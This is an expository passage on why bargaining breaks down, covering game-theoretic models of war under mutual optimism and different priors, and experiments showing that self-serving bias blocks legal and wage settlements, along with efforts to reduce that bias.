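Slantchev and Tarar answer that West may still be too optimistic after a refusal. Suppose East's chance of winning could be 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and West considers these equally likely. West's best offer is 0.15, which East would accept only if its chance were 25 per cent. After a refusal, West would consider 50 and 75 per cent equally likely. If West could make one last offer, it would offer 0.4, and East would refuse again if its chance were 75 per cent.

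They also show that if West can always reopen the talks and East cannot attack without West's consent, West never has to concede anything as long as it is satisfied with the existing division. East is stuck with that division forever, even if it would do better by fighting. A threat of war can win concessions only if there is some point after which West can no longer prevent the war.

Their last argument is that West learns little from seeing East prepare for war, unless East does something that a weak country would find too dangerous to imitate. A strong country wants its rival to know that it is strong, because the rival may then give way, and a weak country can gain by putting on the same show. Gambling is different because a gambler with a good hand wants to hide it, so agreeing to a bet is a sign of real strength.

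### What counts as mutual optimism

In their reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) say that their original assumptions were a thought experiment, not a realistic description of a crisis. They wanted to see whether mutual optimism would cause war in a setting where nothing else could.

They also object to calling both countries optimistic in Slantchev and Tarar's model. East knows its exact chance of winning, so it cannot be too hopeful about it. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, add that the definition of West's optimism is circular, because the threshold is the point at which West starts to risk war. Below the threshold, war becomes less likely as West grows more optimistic. If West correctly thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that East is strong, it makes the low offer and war follows half the time. If the chance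 is 10 per cent and West knows this, it makes the same offer and war follows a tenth of the time.

War and optimism also no longer coincide exactly if East is even slightly unsure how strong West is. Fey and Ramsay show that a weak East must then sometimes fight too, under a standard restriction on what East can infer from an unexpected offer.

The dispute is partly about a definition, but the mechanisms also differ. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, the contract zone is never empty. When East is strong, both countries would prefer any division that gives East between 0.6 and 0.8 to a war, but they miss these deals because West gambles on East being weak. In bargaining models, Fey and Ramsay use the term mutual optimism only when the two countries' expected payoffs from fighting add up to more than one unit, so that no division would satisfy both. Their definition is closer to Blainey's original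 idea.

*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) describes how both sides could hope to win even when one is much stronger. The strong country hopes its enemy will not survive the first battle, and the weak country hopes the strong one lacks the resolve for a longer war. Because they are uncertain about different things, both can have a plausible path to victory.

### When either country can start a war

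Fey and Ramsay later dropped the assumption that both countries must choose war. Their *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) gives an example with a new weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to have the weapon, only a defence against it, or neither, and doesn't know what its rival has. The table shows a country's chance of winning.

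| What the country has | Rival has the weapon | Rival has only a defence | Rival has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Only a defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Peace gives each country 0.5. If war costs each of them 0.05, then on average war looks slightly better than peace both to a country with the weapon and to a country with only a defence. But only countries with the weapon attack. A country with a defence is optimistic because it would do well against a rival with the weapon. Such a rival will attack anyway, so the country's own decision matters only if the rival does not have the weapon. In that case its chance of winning is 50 per cent, so it prefers peace.

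Two countries that each have only a defence are therefore both optimistic about war but stay at peace. A country with the weapon will attack a country with neither the weapon nor a defence, which was pessimistic about war from the start.

War can occur even when both countries are pessimistic about fighting. Suppose a third of countries have a hidden weakness. A country without the weakness has a 65 per cent chance of beating one that has it, and every other war is an even contest. A country without the weakness then has a 55 per cent chance of winning on average. If war lowers its payoff by 0.1, fighting is worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 it gets from peace. But if it expects every rival without the weakness to attack, its own choice matters only when the rival is weak. Fighting is then worth 0.65 minus 0.1, or 0.55, so it attacks too. If every country without the weakness reasons this way,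 the chance of war is 8 in 9. All countries could also stay at peace, because none wants to attack if it expects the others not to.

Fey and Ramsay prove that if war ever occurs in a game of this kind, it must sometimes occur when the two countries are not both optimistic. They compare this to a shared office in which either of two students can turn on the light. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is there, the presence of both is not the cause. Whether one country could be optimistic matters more for war. If one could be, there is always some risk of war, unless the countries choose their actions at random.

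### If the two sides start from different priors

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the common prior in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). In their model, two nations bargain while holding different priors about which would win a fight to the end (Smith and Stam 2006). The dice argument then no longer applies. If East and West are each 65 per cent sure of winning because their priors differ, West's willingness to fight gives East no new information about the war. Both keep demanding 0.55, and the contract zone stays empty.

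Fighting can then end the disagreement by providing evidence. The political scientist Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that countries fight until their estimates of the outcome are close enough for a settlement, and Smith and Stam's work builds on his. Battles provide evidence as rounds of bargaining do in Yildiz's model of learning. The two countries can settle once their optimism is no greater than what they would lose by continuing the war, though they may fight longer if each is waiting to be proved right.

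Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accept that a model of politics with different priors can be mathematically consistent. But they reject Smith and Stam's reasons for thinking models with a common prior are too limited. Smith and Stam think it was necessary to depart from the common prior assumption.

Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that countries with different priors behave exactly like countries that share a prior but make mistakes in processing information. To turn different priors into mistakes, they make two copies of every possible situation, one labelled East and the other West. Each copy gets the probability that the country on its label assigns to that situation, and together the copies form one common prior. If each country wrongly rules out every copy with the other's label, it will value each action just as it did before. Fey and Ramsay also show how to turn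 mistakes into different priors. This equivalence supports the common practice of using different priors to represent bias.

They prefer to model the mistakes directly, because different priors leave the source of the disagreement unexplained. Their approach also shows which mistakes can lead to war. In their original model, war requires both countries' consent, and ignoring bad news is not enough to cause it. Suppose a leader always notices good news but does not realise that silence means bad news. On hearing nothing, this leader relies on the average over good and bad news. That average is accurate, and accurate averages cannot favour war for both countries at once.

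A more serious mistake can lead to war. In one of their examples, the countries might fight in any of three situations. East would win in situation 2, which has a probability of 3/7, and West would win in situations 1 and 3, which each have a probability of 2/7. West cannot tell the situations apart and correctly gives itself a 57 per cent chance of winning. East recognises situation 2 when it occurs, but in situation 1 it thinks the situation is either 1 or 2, and in situation 3 it thinks it is either 2 or 3. East therefore always gives itself at least a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the alternative is an equal split and war costs each country 0.05, both choose to fight.

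East mistakenly keeps hoping for situation 2, although it would have recognised that situation if it were true. Leaders can also end up at war by making the simpler mistake of ruling out the true situation altogether.

### Evidence from real crises

These theories are difficult to test because governments rarely publish honest estimates of their chances in a war. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to measure private information. A country with a secret ally is stronger than its rival realises, so both may overestimate their prospects. Bas and Schub expected such alliances to make conflict more likely. According to *Causes of War*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, countries unaware of these alliances misjudge relative power, which influences their decisions to go to war.

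A link between secret alliances and war could have other causes, since countries that expect war have more reason to look for allies. The link would also fit Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which a country makes a low offer because it does not know how strong its rival is. Secret alliances therefore support the claim that hidden strength is dangerous more than the claim that countries fight because no deal could satisfy both.

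Artificial intelligence may give states a new kind of hidden strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that satellites can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not what its AI systems can do. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that prolonged uncertainty about the technology increases the risk of miscalculation. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI could make it easier or harder for governments to understand their strategic position.

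Even if both countries know how strong they are, they may not know what the other knows, a kind of uncertainty that Thomas Chadefaux has studied. Suppose East is weak, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, and both countries know this. War would again cost each of them 0.1, but this time East makes the only demand. Because West knows East is weak, it would give up at most 0.5. If it thought East was equally likely to be strong or weak, it would give up as much as 0.65. East thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that West doesn't know East is weak, so it demands 0.65. West refuses, and they fight, even though both estimated East's chance of winning correctly.

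The start of the First World War shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a particular war. Fey and Ramsay ask whether German leaders fought because they were optimistic about beating France and Russia, or because they feared that Russia would soon be too strong. The second would be what Fearon called a commitment problem, because a stronger Russia could have broken any deal it had made earlier. Fey and Ramsay quote Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, who saw no alternative to a preventive war. They argue that historians should favour the second explanation because mutual optimism is inconsistent with rational leadership. But that argument is weaker if the leaders had different priors or made serious errors. Moltke also wrote that Germany "could still emerge fairly well from the struggle", so he was optimistic about the war as well as afraid of waiting.

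## The motorcycle accident experiments: one case file, two predictions

In the early 1990s, researchers in economics and law studied disagreement without private information by giving both sides of a dispute the same documents. They asked pairs of students to settle a claim over a traffic accident, and they and others have reused the case several times since.

### The case and the rules

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which one student plays a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of background and testimony from an actual Texas case. The researchers had given the same material to a judge, who awarded the motorcyclist $30,560. The students know that the judge has ruled, but not the amount.

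Each student also knows that the other has read the same pages, so neither can attribute the other's confidence to a document they haven't seen. The students may still have private information about themselves, such as how stubborn they intend to be.

Before negotiating, each student writes down a guess of the judge's award and the settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. In one version of the experiment, described in Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a student earns a $1 bonus for guessing within $5,000 of the award. There is no bonus for the fairness judgment because it has no correct answer.

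The pair then has 30 minutes to settle, in six five-minute periods. In each period, both students submit a bid without seeing the other's. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If not, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If they have not settled after the sixth period, the judge's award takes effect, and each side has paid $25,000 in total fees.

In the version Autor describes, the driver started with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. If the two didn't settle, the driver paid the motorcyclist $3.06, and each of them paid $2.50 in fees. The motorcyclist ended up with 56 cents and the driver with $4.44, so fees took up half of the $10.

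The fee schedule determines how far apart a pair's predictions of the award can be and still leave a settlement both prefer to waiting for the judge. Settling in the first period saves the two sides a combined $50,000 in fees. The saving falls by $10,000 each period and reaches zero in the sixth. Suppose the motorcyclist expects an award of $40,000 and the driver expects $25,000. In the first period, she would accept anything above $15,000 rather than wait, and he would pay anything below $50,000. By the fourth period, the contract zone has shrunk to between $30,000 and $35,000. In the fifth it is empty, because she wants at least $35,000 and he will pay no more than $30,000.

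### Predictions that favour one's own side

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues (1993) ran the experiment with undergraduates and law students to test Priest and Klein's assumption that litigants' errors favour neither side on average. If the assumption were right, the motorcyclists' and drivers' guesses would be about the same on average.

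Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler report in *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* that the motorcyclists' predictions of the award were on average $14,527 higher than the drivers'. The gap in what the two sides considered fair was larger, at $17,709. Pairs whose predictions were further apart were much more likely to reach an impasse.

A later run of the same case indicates how strong this link is. Babcock and colleagues compared 39 pairs who settled with 10 who did not; about half of all the pairs had received an exercise meant to reduce the bias. The motorcyclist's guess was on average $6,562 above the driver's among pairs who settled, and $41,800 above among those who did not. Under the fee schedule, a pair with the smaller gap has a contract zone in five of the six periods, while a pair with the larger gap has one only in the first period. The average failing pair could thus have found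 a deal that both expected to beat the judge's ruling, but only in the first five minutes.

### Telling students their role after they have read the file

These results do not prove that biased predictions cause impasse. Combativeness might lead a motorcyclist both to predict a high award and to refuse to make concessions, without the prediction causing the impasse. A student who plans to bargain hard might also write down a high prediction to justify doing so.

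For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, the same four researchers therefore changed the order of events. Some students learned their role before reading the file and writing down their two figures, while others learned it afterward, just before the negotiation. Both groups had the same information, including their role, by the time the bargaining began. As Autor explains, the researchers expected the order to matter because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

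Pairs who learned their roles before reading the case file were more likely to end in impasse than pairs who learned them afterward. Combative people were as likely to be in one group as in the other, so temperament cannot explain the difference. Autor also points out that once the analysis accounts for differences in how the students perceived the case, the order no longer seems to matter, as we would expect if learning the role early causes impasse by changing how people see the case rather than, say, by giving them longer to grow attached to their side.

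That second step is less secure than the first because the researchers could randomly assign who learned their role early, but not who formed a biased view. Two pairs with the same gap in perceptions may differ in other ways that affect settlement.

### A smaller effect in the replication

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. As in 1995, fewer pairs settled when the students knew their roles before studying the file, but the effect was substantially smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner also ran a Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing hypotheses explain the data. Most of the credibility shifted to the hypothesis that learning the roles first has no effect. They attribute this result to the small size of the effect in a tightly controlled laboratory, and consider the replication successful.

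That verdict seems generous. A much weaker effect in the same direction is some support for the original claim, and an analysis of this kind can favour "no effect" when the true effect is smaller than the original estimate but not zero. Still, the replication makes it unwise to rely on the size of the 1995 effect. If face-to-face bargaining explains the larger effect, dealing with an opponent in person must add to the bias from reading the file, and neither experiment shows how.

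Autor lists more general reasons for caution: the students' inexperience, the low stakes, and the chance that people in experiments behave as they think the researchers want. The last is probably the least serious here, because each student experienced only one order of events and had no reason to think the order was the point of the experiment.

Jolls and colleagues argue that the artificial setting in some ways makes the result more striking, since the students took on the outlook of a role they had held only while reading the file. They also cite a survey of 205 bankruptcy lawyers and 150 bankruptcy judges. Thirty-two per cent of the lawyers said they never ask the court for more than their normal hourly rates, but the judges thought that only 11 per cent of lawyers never do. Training does not seem to remove the bias, though the survey cannot show which group was closer to the truth.

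### Weighing the arguments or remembering them

Students in the accident experiment read the same 27 pages but made different forecasts. After the negotiation, they rated 16 arguments, eight for each side, from 0 to 10 by how much importance a judge would give each one. In Hippel and Hoeppner's data, self-serving weighing of the arguments accounts for the whole effect that knowing one's role early has on settlement. This supports Babcock and Loewenstein's view that the bias comes from weighing information selectively, but the evidence is not very strong because the effect is small and uncertain.

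Thompson and Loewenstein found something different in a simulated dispute over teachers' pay. Some of their negotiators received a page of background facts, some favouring the teachers and others the school board. A separate group of 28 people had judged the page to be neutral overall. After bargaining, the negotiators listed the facts they could remember and rated how important each one was. On average they remembered 4.18 facts that helped their own side and 3.52 that helped the other, but they rated the two kinds as equally important.

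Board members who remembered more facts favoring their own side thought a lower salary was fair, by about $37 for each extra fact. Teachers who remembered more facts favoring their side thought a higher salary was fair, by $44 per fact, though that result was only marginally significant.

A difference in method may reconcile the two sets of findings. The students in the accident case rated a fixed list of arguments, including ones they might have forgotten. Thompson and Loewenstein's negotiators rated only the facts they remembered. As Thompson and Loewenstein note, people may dismiss an inconvenient fact when they first read it and then fail to recall it. The facts they recalled would then be the ones they had thought important, whichever side those facts favoured.

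Which explanation is right matters in practice. A reminder of the other side's arguments should help negotiators who have only forgotten them, but it will not change the minds of those who remember the arguments and give them too little weight.

### Strikes over a fair wage

Even people who are not negotiating tend to define fairness in their own favour. Thompson and Loewenstein describe an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, who asked people to imagine that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work and to name a fair payment for another who had worked ten. People who imagined working the ten hours thought they should get $35.24, nearly the same hourly rate. Those who imagined working the seven hours thought the other person should get $30.29.

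In their own first experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein looked at how such differences affect bargaining. They divided 42 business students into pairs to negotiate a wage at a small steel company. Each pair exchanged written offers without speaking, and each exchange counted as a day. After two days without a deal, the union went on strike. Each additional dollar in the hourly wage above $10 was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million. A strike of D days cost the union

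$50,000 × D + $5,000 × D²

and management

$100,000 × D + $15,000 × D².

Before bargaining, the students playing the union put the fair wage at $10.61 on average, and those playing management put it at $10.46. Strikes lasted 7.4 days on average, and each extra 10 cents of disagreement about the fair wage was associated with about 1.4 more days on strike. This disagreement accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length.

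The strikes cost far more than the disagreement seems to justify. The average gap of 15 cents was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. An average management team could have given the union everything the union considered fair for about half of what such a strike cost management.

The second experiment, on teachers' pay, had 180 participants, and all but four of the 90 pairs went on strike. Both sides knew what each salary was worth to the other and what each day of striking would cost. When Thompson and Loewenstein asked before the negotiation what salary would be fair, the teachers' figure was $355 above the board's. When they asked other pairs afterwards, the difference was $170. The gap before bargaining predicted the length of the strike well, with a correlation of 0.50, but the gap after bargaining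 was almost unrelated to it.

Only 22 per cent of the pairs who had read the page of background facts settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43 per cent of the pairs who had not. The teachers who had read it also thought they deserved more. Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that giving negotiators more information "can throw fuel on the fires of dispute". But the data don't fully support this conclusion, because the pairs with the extra information did not strike for longer than the others.

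In an experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, two people had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was that player's chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one and $5 for the other. The $20 player tended to argue for 50 tickets each. If the $5 player knew both prizes, he argued for 80 tickets, which would make their average winnings equal. Pairs were more likely to end without a deal when the $5 player had this information, because it gave him a respectable reason to ask for more than half.

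### Overconfidence when the fallback is zero

In these strike experiments, a bargainer still has to guess how long the other side will hold out. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* describes an experiment at the University of Lausanne with a simpler fallback. If two people failed to agree within ten minutes, both got nothing, and both knew this from the start.

The 190 participants first took a 46-question general knowledge quiz, half of them an easy version and half a hard one. People who take an easy quiz tend to overestimate how well they did compared with others, because they forget that everyone else found it easy too. A hard quiz has the opposite effect. The researchers then matched the participants at random into 95 pairs. A pair whose average rank in the quiz was in the better half of its group had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and the other pairs had 20. Each person learned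 which partner had done better, but not by how much, and then predicted how a neutral arbitrator would divide the money.

After the easy quiz, 15 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent after the hard one. All the failures in the easy group came from pairs with only 20 francs to divide, 28 per cent of whom left with nothing. The easy quiz also increased disagreement about what would be a fair division, whether the sum was large or small. But pairs with 39 francs made concessions until they reached a deal, usually an equal split, while overconfident pairs with 20 francs made few concessions. The small sum meant that the pair together had done badly, so someone who was sure of having done well could easily conclude that the other person was responsible.

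Mutual optimism about the fallback cannot have caused these failures, because nobody could have expected more than zero from an impasse. Every division that gave both people something was therefore in the contract zone.

The percentages represent only seven failures among 47 pairs after the easy quiz and two among 48 after the hard one. If the quiz made no difference, at least seven of the nine failures would fall in the easy group by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The comparison between large and small sums is also weakened because the sums depended on quiz results rather than random assignment, so pairs with 20 francs may have differed from the others in more than the amount at stake.

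### A model in which both sides know the fallback

Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, asks how biased ideas of fairness could lead to impasse when neither side is wrong about what it would get without a deal. In her model, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, each gets an outside payment whose size both know.

People in the model care about money, but they also dislike receiving more or less than they think is fair. Each believes that a person's fair share of the total is

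½ × [1 + γ × (own outside payment − other's outside payment)],

where the outside payments are fractions of the total. The number γ measures how much the outside payments should count. If γ is 0, the fair outcome is an equal split. If γ is 1, each person should get his or her outside payment plus half of whatever is left. Someone with a large outside payment will find it convenient to believe in a high γ, and someone with a small one will prefer a low γ.

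Suppose Ana proposes how to divide 100 units with Ben. If he refuses, he gets 40 and she gets nothing. Ana thinks the fair outcome is 50 each, while Ben thinks it is 70 for him and 30 for her. Suppose also that Ben loses half a unit of satisfaction for each unit by which his lead over Ana falls short of the lead he thinks fair. He will then refuse any offer below 55. An offer of 55 would put him 10 units ahead of Ana instead of 40, so he would lose 15 units of satisfaction and value the offer at 40, the same as he gets by refusing.

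Ana would offer 55 if she knew this, since she would keep 45 instead of getting nothing. But she is what Kohnz calls naive, meaning she thinks her own view of fairness is impartial and assumes that Ben shares it. Someone who believed in equal shares would be uncomfortable taking 40 while Ana got nothing. If each unit of unfair advantage reduces his satisfaction by a quarter of a unit, he would accept an offer of 40. Ana therefore offers 40, and Ben refuses.

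Biased ideas of fairness are not enough to produce this impasse. Kohnz shows that a proposer who understands that the other person sees fairness differently always makes an acceptable offer, however biased both of them are. The talks break down only because Ana wrongly predicts what Ben will accept. This is also a forecasting error, but about Ben's sense of justice rather than the value of the fallback.

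The evidence on self-serving bias that Yildiz reports does not fit this kind of naivety very well. If people notice the bias in others and miss it only in themselves, Ana should expect Ben to exaggerate what he deserves. She might think he is being unreasonable, but she would still know to offer more than 40. Kohnz's proposer also gets only one chance, whereas a student in the accident experiment whose first bid failed had up to five more chances to learn that the other side wanted more.

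### A wrong forecast or a refusal to accept less than seems fair

Suppose a student playing the motorcyclist turns down $30,000. A reliable estimate of the judge's award should persuade her to resume negotiating if she refused because she expected the judge to award her much more, but it won't if she refused because she thinks she deserves $50,000.

The accident experiments cannot fully separate these possibilities. Reading the file in a role can bias both a student's prediction and her idea of a fair settlement, so changing when she learns her role can change both. The 1995 experiment is good evidence that bias causes impasse, but it does not show which judgment is responsible. Loewenstein and colleagues leaned towards fairness. The students in the 1993 experiment seemed to them to care more about reaching a settlement they considered fair than about maximizing their expected payoff.

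The fee schedule supports them up to a point. Most pairs' predictions were close enough to leave a contract zone for much of the half-hour, and a pair that cared only about money should have settled in the first period to save the most in fees. But a wide gap in predictions leaves much less time for ordinary haggling. A motorcyclist who holds out for 20 minutes for a better price may find that the zone has closed. The average gap of $41,800 among the failing pairs is consistent with this happening often.

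Other experiments show that each cause can matter largely on its own. In the Lausanne experiment, there was no award to predict, but some pairs still failed to settle. In Andreoni and Madoff's inheritance experiment, the siblings had the same claims whether the rule was winner-take-all or a judge promised to divide the money fairly. Fewer pairs settled under winner-take-all, which magnifies differences in predictions. However, the judge's promise may also make people more willing to compromise.

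A cleaner test would be to tell both students the award is $30,560 just before they start bargaining, while still varying whether they learn their roles before or after reading the case file. In the first period, any settlement between $5,560 and $55,560 would then be better for both students than the judge's ruling. If pairs who learned their roles before reading still failed to settle more often, wrong forecasts of the award could not explain it.

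## Experiments that tried to remove the bias

Students who learned their role only after reading the accident file settled more often, but courts could not use this as a remedy because real litigants know from the start which side they are on. Researchers therefore looked for a remedy that would work on people who had already read the evidence as a plaintiff or a defendant.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

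Babcock and colleagues took their idea from earlier experiments on overconfidence. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were less overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions if they first listed reasons they might be wrong.

Babcock and colleagues tried a similar exercise with the accident case. Ninety-eight MBA students from the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania bargained in pairs, and the results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. In 23 pairs, both students read the file in their roles and then read a short note about how disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so the judge's ruling surprises them. The note included instructions for the students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs bargained without this exercise.

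| | No exercise | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of periods to settle (impasse counted as 7) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the two predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the exercise, and one failed with it. If the exercise had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about 1 per cent of the time. The sample is small, so the true effect could be much smaller than the observed 31 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

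### Why the remaining gap stopped mattering

The exercise removed the systematic bias in the predictions, but much disagreement remained. Among the pairs who listed weaknesses, the driver was as likely as the motorcyclist to expect the higher award. The gap between their predictions varied more than in the other pairs, with a standard deviation of about $29,000 compared with $20,000.

Pairs with larger gaps took longer to settle, but only if they had not done the exercise. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the exercise helped both by shrinking the gap and by weakening its effect on the bargaining.

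The second effect might occur because people who have just written down the flaws in their case are less sure of their predictions. This would make no difference in the standard settlement model, where only a party's average expectation matters. But a motorcyclist who dislikes risk would accept less if she felt less sure of the award. She might also start to treat the driver's low offer as evidence that her guess is too high, as Aumann's reasoning implies she should, though most litigants seem not to do this.

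There is also a simpler explanation. If the motorcyclist expects a lower award than the driver does, the pair has a wide contract zone whether their predictions differ by $5,000 or $40,000. About half the pairs who did the exercise were in this position, so the size of the gap should have had less effect on them. With only 23 pairs, only one of which failed to settle, the data cannot show whether the exercise also changed how the students used their predictions.

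### Warnings, essays and rewards

Other attempts to remove the bias did much less. Landeo describes two from Babcock and Loewenstein's 1997 review, both using the accident case. In one, students read a paragraph about self-serving bias and its consequences, and took a short test on it, before making their predictions. The warning changed neither the gap in their predictions nor the settlement rate. According to Babcock and colleagues, the students expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Students who understand the warning this way have another reason to dismiss the other side's estimate.

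In the second attempt, students wrote an essay arguing their opponent's case before they negotiated. Their expectations moved slightly further apart, if they moved at all, and the settlement rate stayed the same. This is surprising because arguing the other side's case seems similar to listing the weaknesses in one's own. One possible reason is that a student who thinks her opponent has a poor case can write a poor essay for him and come away reassured, whereas she has to admit that something counts against her to list a weakness. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

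The failed warning is some evidence against the objection that the successful exercise worked because its instructions hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. According to the full instructions, which appear in Stark and Milyavsky (2019), *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, plaintiffs' figures were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and pairs who differed widely were more likely to end up in court. A cooperative student might have adjusted her prediction in response. But the students who received only the warning had similar information, and it did not change their predictions. Students also had a reason to ignore any hints, because they earned a reward for an accurate prediction and a better grade for a better deal. However, asking students to list weaknesses also hinted that their case was weaker than they thought, and no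 comparison separates the effect of that hint from the effect of making the list.

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) tested a reminder to be neutral. Over six semesters, 391 law students held short mock Supreme Court arguments about a real insider-trading case and then predicted the result. Half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defence. In the last two semesters, a randomly chosen half of the students were told before predicting that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The difference between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw this message and 31 points among those who learned their roles in class and did not see it. The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit, but the result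 gives little reason to expect one.

The message did appear to make students on both sides more likely to predict a government win, but this did not bring the two sides' predictions closer together. Spamann suggests that the message may have pushed students towards even odds, since most had expected the government to lose.

Paying people to be accurate has not helped much either. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, who offered students €100 for correctly predicting the ruling in a simulated criminal case. The students still favoured the side they had worked for.

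Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, had more success with warnings. Among the 166 people acting as legal advisers in the study, those on the claimant's side expected awards 69 per cent higher than those on the defendant's side did. Jeklic tried alerting them to the bias, asking them to consider the other side's perspective, and "dialectical bootstrapping", in which people make a second estimate assuming their first was wrong and then combine the two. These measures reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, so warnings can help, though they do not seem to be enough.

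### When more information drives the two sides apart

Courts usually try to narrow disagreements by making each side show the other its evidence. This can widen the disagreements instead if each side reads the evidence selectively.

Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant both think at first that the plaintiff has an even chance of winning. They then read a file of ten equally important facts, five for each side. A neutral reader would multiply the odds of the favoured side by 1.2 for each fact and finish back at 50 per cent. But each party counts every two of the other side's facts as one, so the plaintiff now puts her chance at 61 per cent and the defendant puts it at 39 per cent. With twenty facts, evenly divided, their estimates would be 71 and 29 per cent. With four, they would be about 55 and 45 per cent. If a gap of more than 20 points rules out a settlement, as in the earlier lawsuit,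 these two could settle after reading four facts but not after reading ten.

Evidence that both sides interpret the same way moves their estimates closer together again. Suppose that after the ten facts a video turns up, and both agree that it multiplies the plaintiff's odds of winning by nine. The plaintiff's estimate rises to 93 per cent and the defendant's to 85 per cent, which cuts the gap from 22 percentage points to 8.

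In a bargaining experiment reported in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, Loewenstein and Moore (2004) found that when shared information was open to several interpretations, the parties' expectations moved apart and they took longer to settle. When the information had only one obvious interpretation, their expectations converged and they settled sooner. These results are clearer evidence than Thompson and Loewenstein's mixed results on teachers' pay.

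The result also limits what courts can expect from an early exchange of documents. Vasserman and Yildiz argue for scheduling the exchange early, but they assume the evidence is decisive, such as a surveillance tape. Exchanging ambiguous emails could leave the two sides further apart than before.

Another approach is to control how people combine the evidence. Spamann describes an experiment by Mark Schweizer in which participants estimated each probability needed for a calculation, then saw the result worked out by the rules of probability. This eliminated the bias caused by their roles. Judging each piece of evidence separately may give people less freedom to weigh it according to the conclusion they favour. Schweizer's participants, like those of Babcock and colleagues, were not lawyers or judging a legal question.

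### Tests on law students and practising lawyers

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the weaknesses exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who read the accident file as lawyers for one side. They raised the sums in the case by half to allow for inflation and removed a sentence they thought too suggestive from the instructions. They also changed the fairness question to ask what settlement the students themselves considered fair, instead of what a neutral third party would consider fair.

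Without the exercise, students acting for the motorcyclist predicted an award $8,172 higher than those acting for the driver did. With it, they predicted an award $3,065 lower than the driver's side did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The exercise barely changed the gap between the two sides' views of what was fair, which was $16,351 without it and $15,684 with it.

Most students took the task seriously. One acting for the driver wrote that the driver's poor memory of the day undermined his claim to have been sober, and one acting for the motorcyclist noted how long the motorcyclist had waited to see a doctor. People who can list the weaknesses in their own case on request have noticed them, but they seem to give them too little weight until someone asks.

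If the exercise corrects predictions but not ideas of fairness, the higher settlement rate among the MBA students suggests that wrong predictions, rather than ideas of fairness, had been blocking deals. But this inference combines two experiments with different instructions, and Babcock and colleagues did not report whether their exercise changed the students' views of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky did not study the students' negotiations, so their results don't show whether better predictions led to more settlements. The bias in their untreated group was also only marginally significant, so the exercise had little bias to remove.

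For judgments of fairness, they suggest asking each side to imagine how the dispute looks to the other, though they did not test this. For example, the driver's lawyer might try to think of an innocent reason why the motorcyclist took two months to see a doctor.

The exercise has worked less well with real cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, the survey that found experienced lawyers overconfident, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked some of the 481 participants to give reasons why they might miss their goals. According to a summary in *Are lawyers any good at predicting the outcomes of their cases?*, this did not make their confidence more accurate. The lawyers had real clients and had often spent months on a case, so they may have had answers ready for every weakness they listed. The survey tested only how well lawyers predicted their own results, so it does not show whether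 the exercise would have helped them settle.

Experience alone is unlikely to remove the bias. Babcock and colleagues point out that people would have to go to trial many times and do worse than they expected before they suspected their own judgment, and even then they could blame unfair judges. Using grades as the stake is a lesser worry, because earlier runs of the accident case gave similar results when the students bargained for money.

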